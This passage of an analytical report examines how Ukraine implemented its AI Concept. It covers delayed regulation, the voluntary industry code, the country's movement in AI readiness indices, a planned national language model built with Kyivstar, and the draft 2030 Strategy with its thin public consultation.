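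The ministry justified waiting by arguing that, without time and tools to prepare, many companies would break the new rules and the state would be unable to find and fine them all. This is a reasonable argument for a country that is at war and has few regulators. But waiting also means that for several years the new policy gives a person harmed by an AI system little beyond companies' promises.

Several of the tools now exist. The draft 2030 Strategy lists a sandbox for AI and blockchain products, ten sets of sector guidelines, a voluntary code signed by 14 companies, and the use of a Council of Europe method for assessing risks to human rights. According to Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI*, the 14 companies formed a self-regulatory organisation, with a civil society group, the Center for Democracy and the Rule of Law, as its secretariat. The committee and the ministry have updated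 the glossary of AI terms as part of the same programme. The policy produced these tools, but their existence doesn't show that companies have changed their behaviour.

The law is taking longer. The Atlantic Council article *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, written from the Ukrainian authorities' perspective, described a preparatory phase of two to three years. The draft 2030 Strategy dates that phase to 2024–2027 and schedules full alignment with EU rules for 2027–2030. Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in May 2025, but parliament must still ratify it, according to the ministry's explanatory note to the draft.

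In August 2026 a parliamentary working group was still going through an AI bill section by section. The new digital minister, O. Ferchuk, told members that the EU's very strict regulation of AI does not speed up product development, but she accepted that Ukraine had to write such a law anyway.

### The rankings

In May 2020 the ministry hoped Ukraine would reach the world's top ten. If it meant the Government AI Readiness Index, Ukraine is still well outside the top ten, having risen from 57th in 2020 to 54th in 2024 and 41st in 2025. That gain of 16 places is within the 10 to 20 that the ministry forecast in October 2020. In the International Monetary Fund's separate AI preparedness index, Ukraine was 62nd in 2023.

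The timing is weak evidence that the first action plan improved Ukraine's ranking. Ukraine rose only three places in the Oxford Insights index over the four years the plan covered, then 13 in a single year. The plan may have taken time to have an effect, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But the jump could also have come from a change in how Oxford Insights calculates the index, or from other countries falling in the ranking.

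Even a steady rise in Ukraine's rank would not show that the Concept caused it. A country's rank also depends on how other countries score, and digital services that Ukraine was building anyway raise its score on a government readiness index. In 2024 Ukraine ranked fifth in the United Nations' index of online services and first in its index of electronic participation, neither of which measures AI. Having a national AI strategy has also counted toward the readiness score, so the Concept could raise Ukraine's score just by existing. A better test would compare Ukraine, on particular measures, with similar countries that had no such plan.

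The ministry still uses rankings as a target. Ferchuk told parliament that her main measure of success in this field at the end of 2027 would be a rise in Ukraine's readiness to use AI, especially in the public sector. A ministry judged by an index has an incentive to work on whatever the index measures, and the index may give less weight to small businesses' use of AI than to a new government service.

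### Molchanovskyi's own judgements

There seems to be no interview, article or talk in which Molchanovskyi says which of the Concept's measures the government completed, missed or delivered late. The closest thing to a judgement is the assessment of Ukraine's readiness for AI that he presented in April 2026. A whole team produced it, and it assessed the country's readiness rather than whether ministries had carried out the Concept's measures.

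The lack of public criticism doesn't mean he is satisfied. As chairman he can raise problems with officials directly, and he may prefer to do so while he is working on one of the ministry's projects.

The national language model is the project where Molchanovskyi's own responsibility is easiest to check against the official record. In August 2026 Ferchuk said that the ministry and Kyivstar planned to finish the model by the end of the year and release it publicly in January 2027. They had not yet decided whether everyone could use it or whether users would have to go through an access procedure. An official added that the state would own all rights. If the model is late or poor, that will be evidence about the project Molchanovskyi helps to run, but only weak evidence about the Concept, which came several years earlier.

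### The draft 2030 Strategy

The government gave its own assessment of the Concept in the draft 2030 Strategy, which the digital ministry published for comment in March 2026 with the notice *The Path to AI Development by 2030*. According to the English version, the Concept laid the foundation of state policy on AI and brought "significant progress" in the population's digital literacy, but its provisions "have now been exhausted" because AI, the security situation and international standards had all changed so much.

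Digital literacy is the only specific social result this passage credits to the Concept, and there are no figures from before and after 2020 to support the claim. In the more modest version that the ministry published in June, the passage on the Concept still credits it with laying a foundation but leaves out digital literacy. It adds that the ministry developed the roadmap and the White Paper to carry out the Concept's priority tasks. This is a better claim, because those documents exist and deal with a problem the Concept had named.

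The new text would repeal the Concept but keeps its definition of AI almost word for word. It adds a separate definition of an AI system that is closer to the one in EU law, and it ranks its priorities. Defence comes first, as the place to build skills and computing power, followed by public administration and sectors such as education, health and energy, and then exports. The Concept listed its eight fields without ranking them, which gave ministries little help in deciding how to spend a small budget.

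The formal consultation ran from 15 to 30 June 2026 and changed very little. The ministry's report on it records only one participant, the telecoms association TELAS, which made three proposals. The ministry accepted two:

- The draft already named dependence on foreign cloud services as a threat, and now specifies that the danger is to the state's information resources.
- A future AI regulator must not duplicate the powers of other state bodies.

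It rejected a sentence warning that state platforms should not lead to a state monopoly, arguing that competition law already covers this and that the platforms are not commercial. TELAS's concern was reasonable, though, because a free government service can push out private competitors without making any money. One participant is very few for a national strategy, especially compared with the 200 external reviewers Goncharuk counted for the Concept, although people had an earlier chance to comment after the March publication.

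dev.ua reported that the Cabinet was preparing to approve the Strategy together with its plan for 2026–2028. It had not done so by 20 August 2026, when Ferchuk told parliament that the ministry was still developing it. The Concept remains in force until the Cabinet adopts the new order, but its second action plan runs out at the end of 2026.
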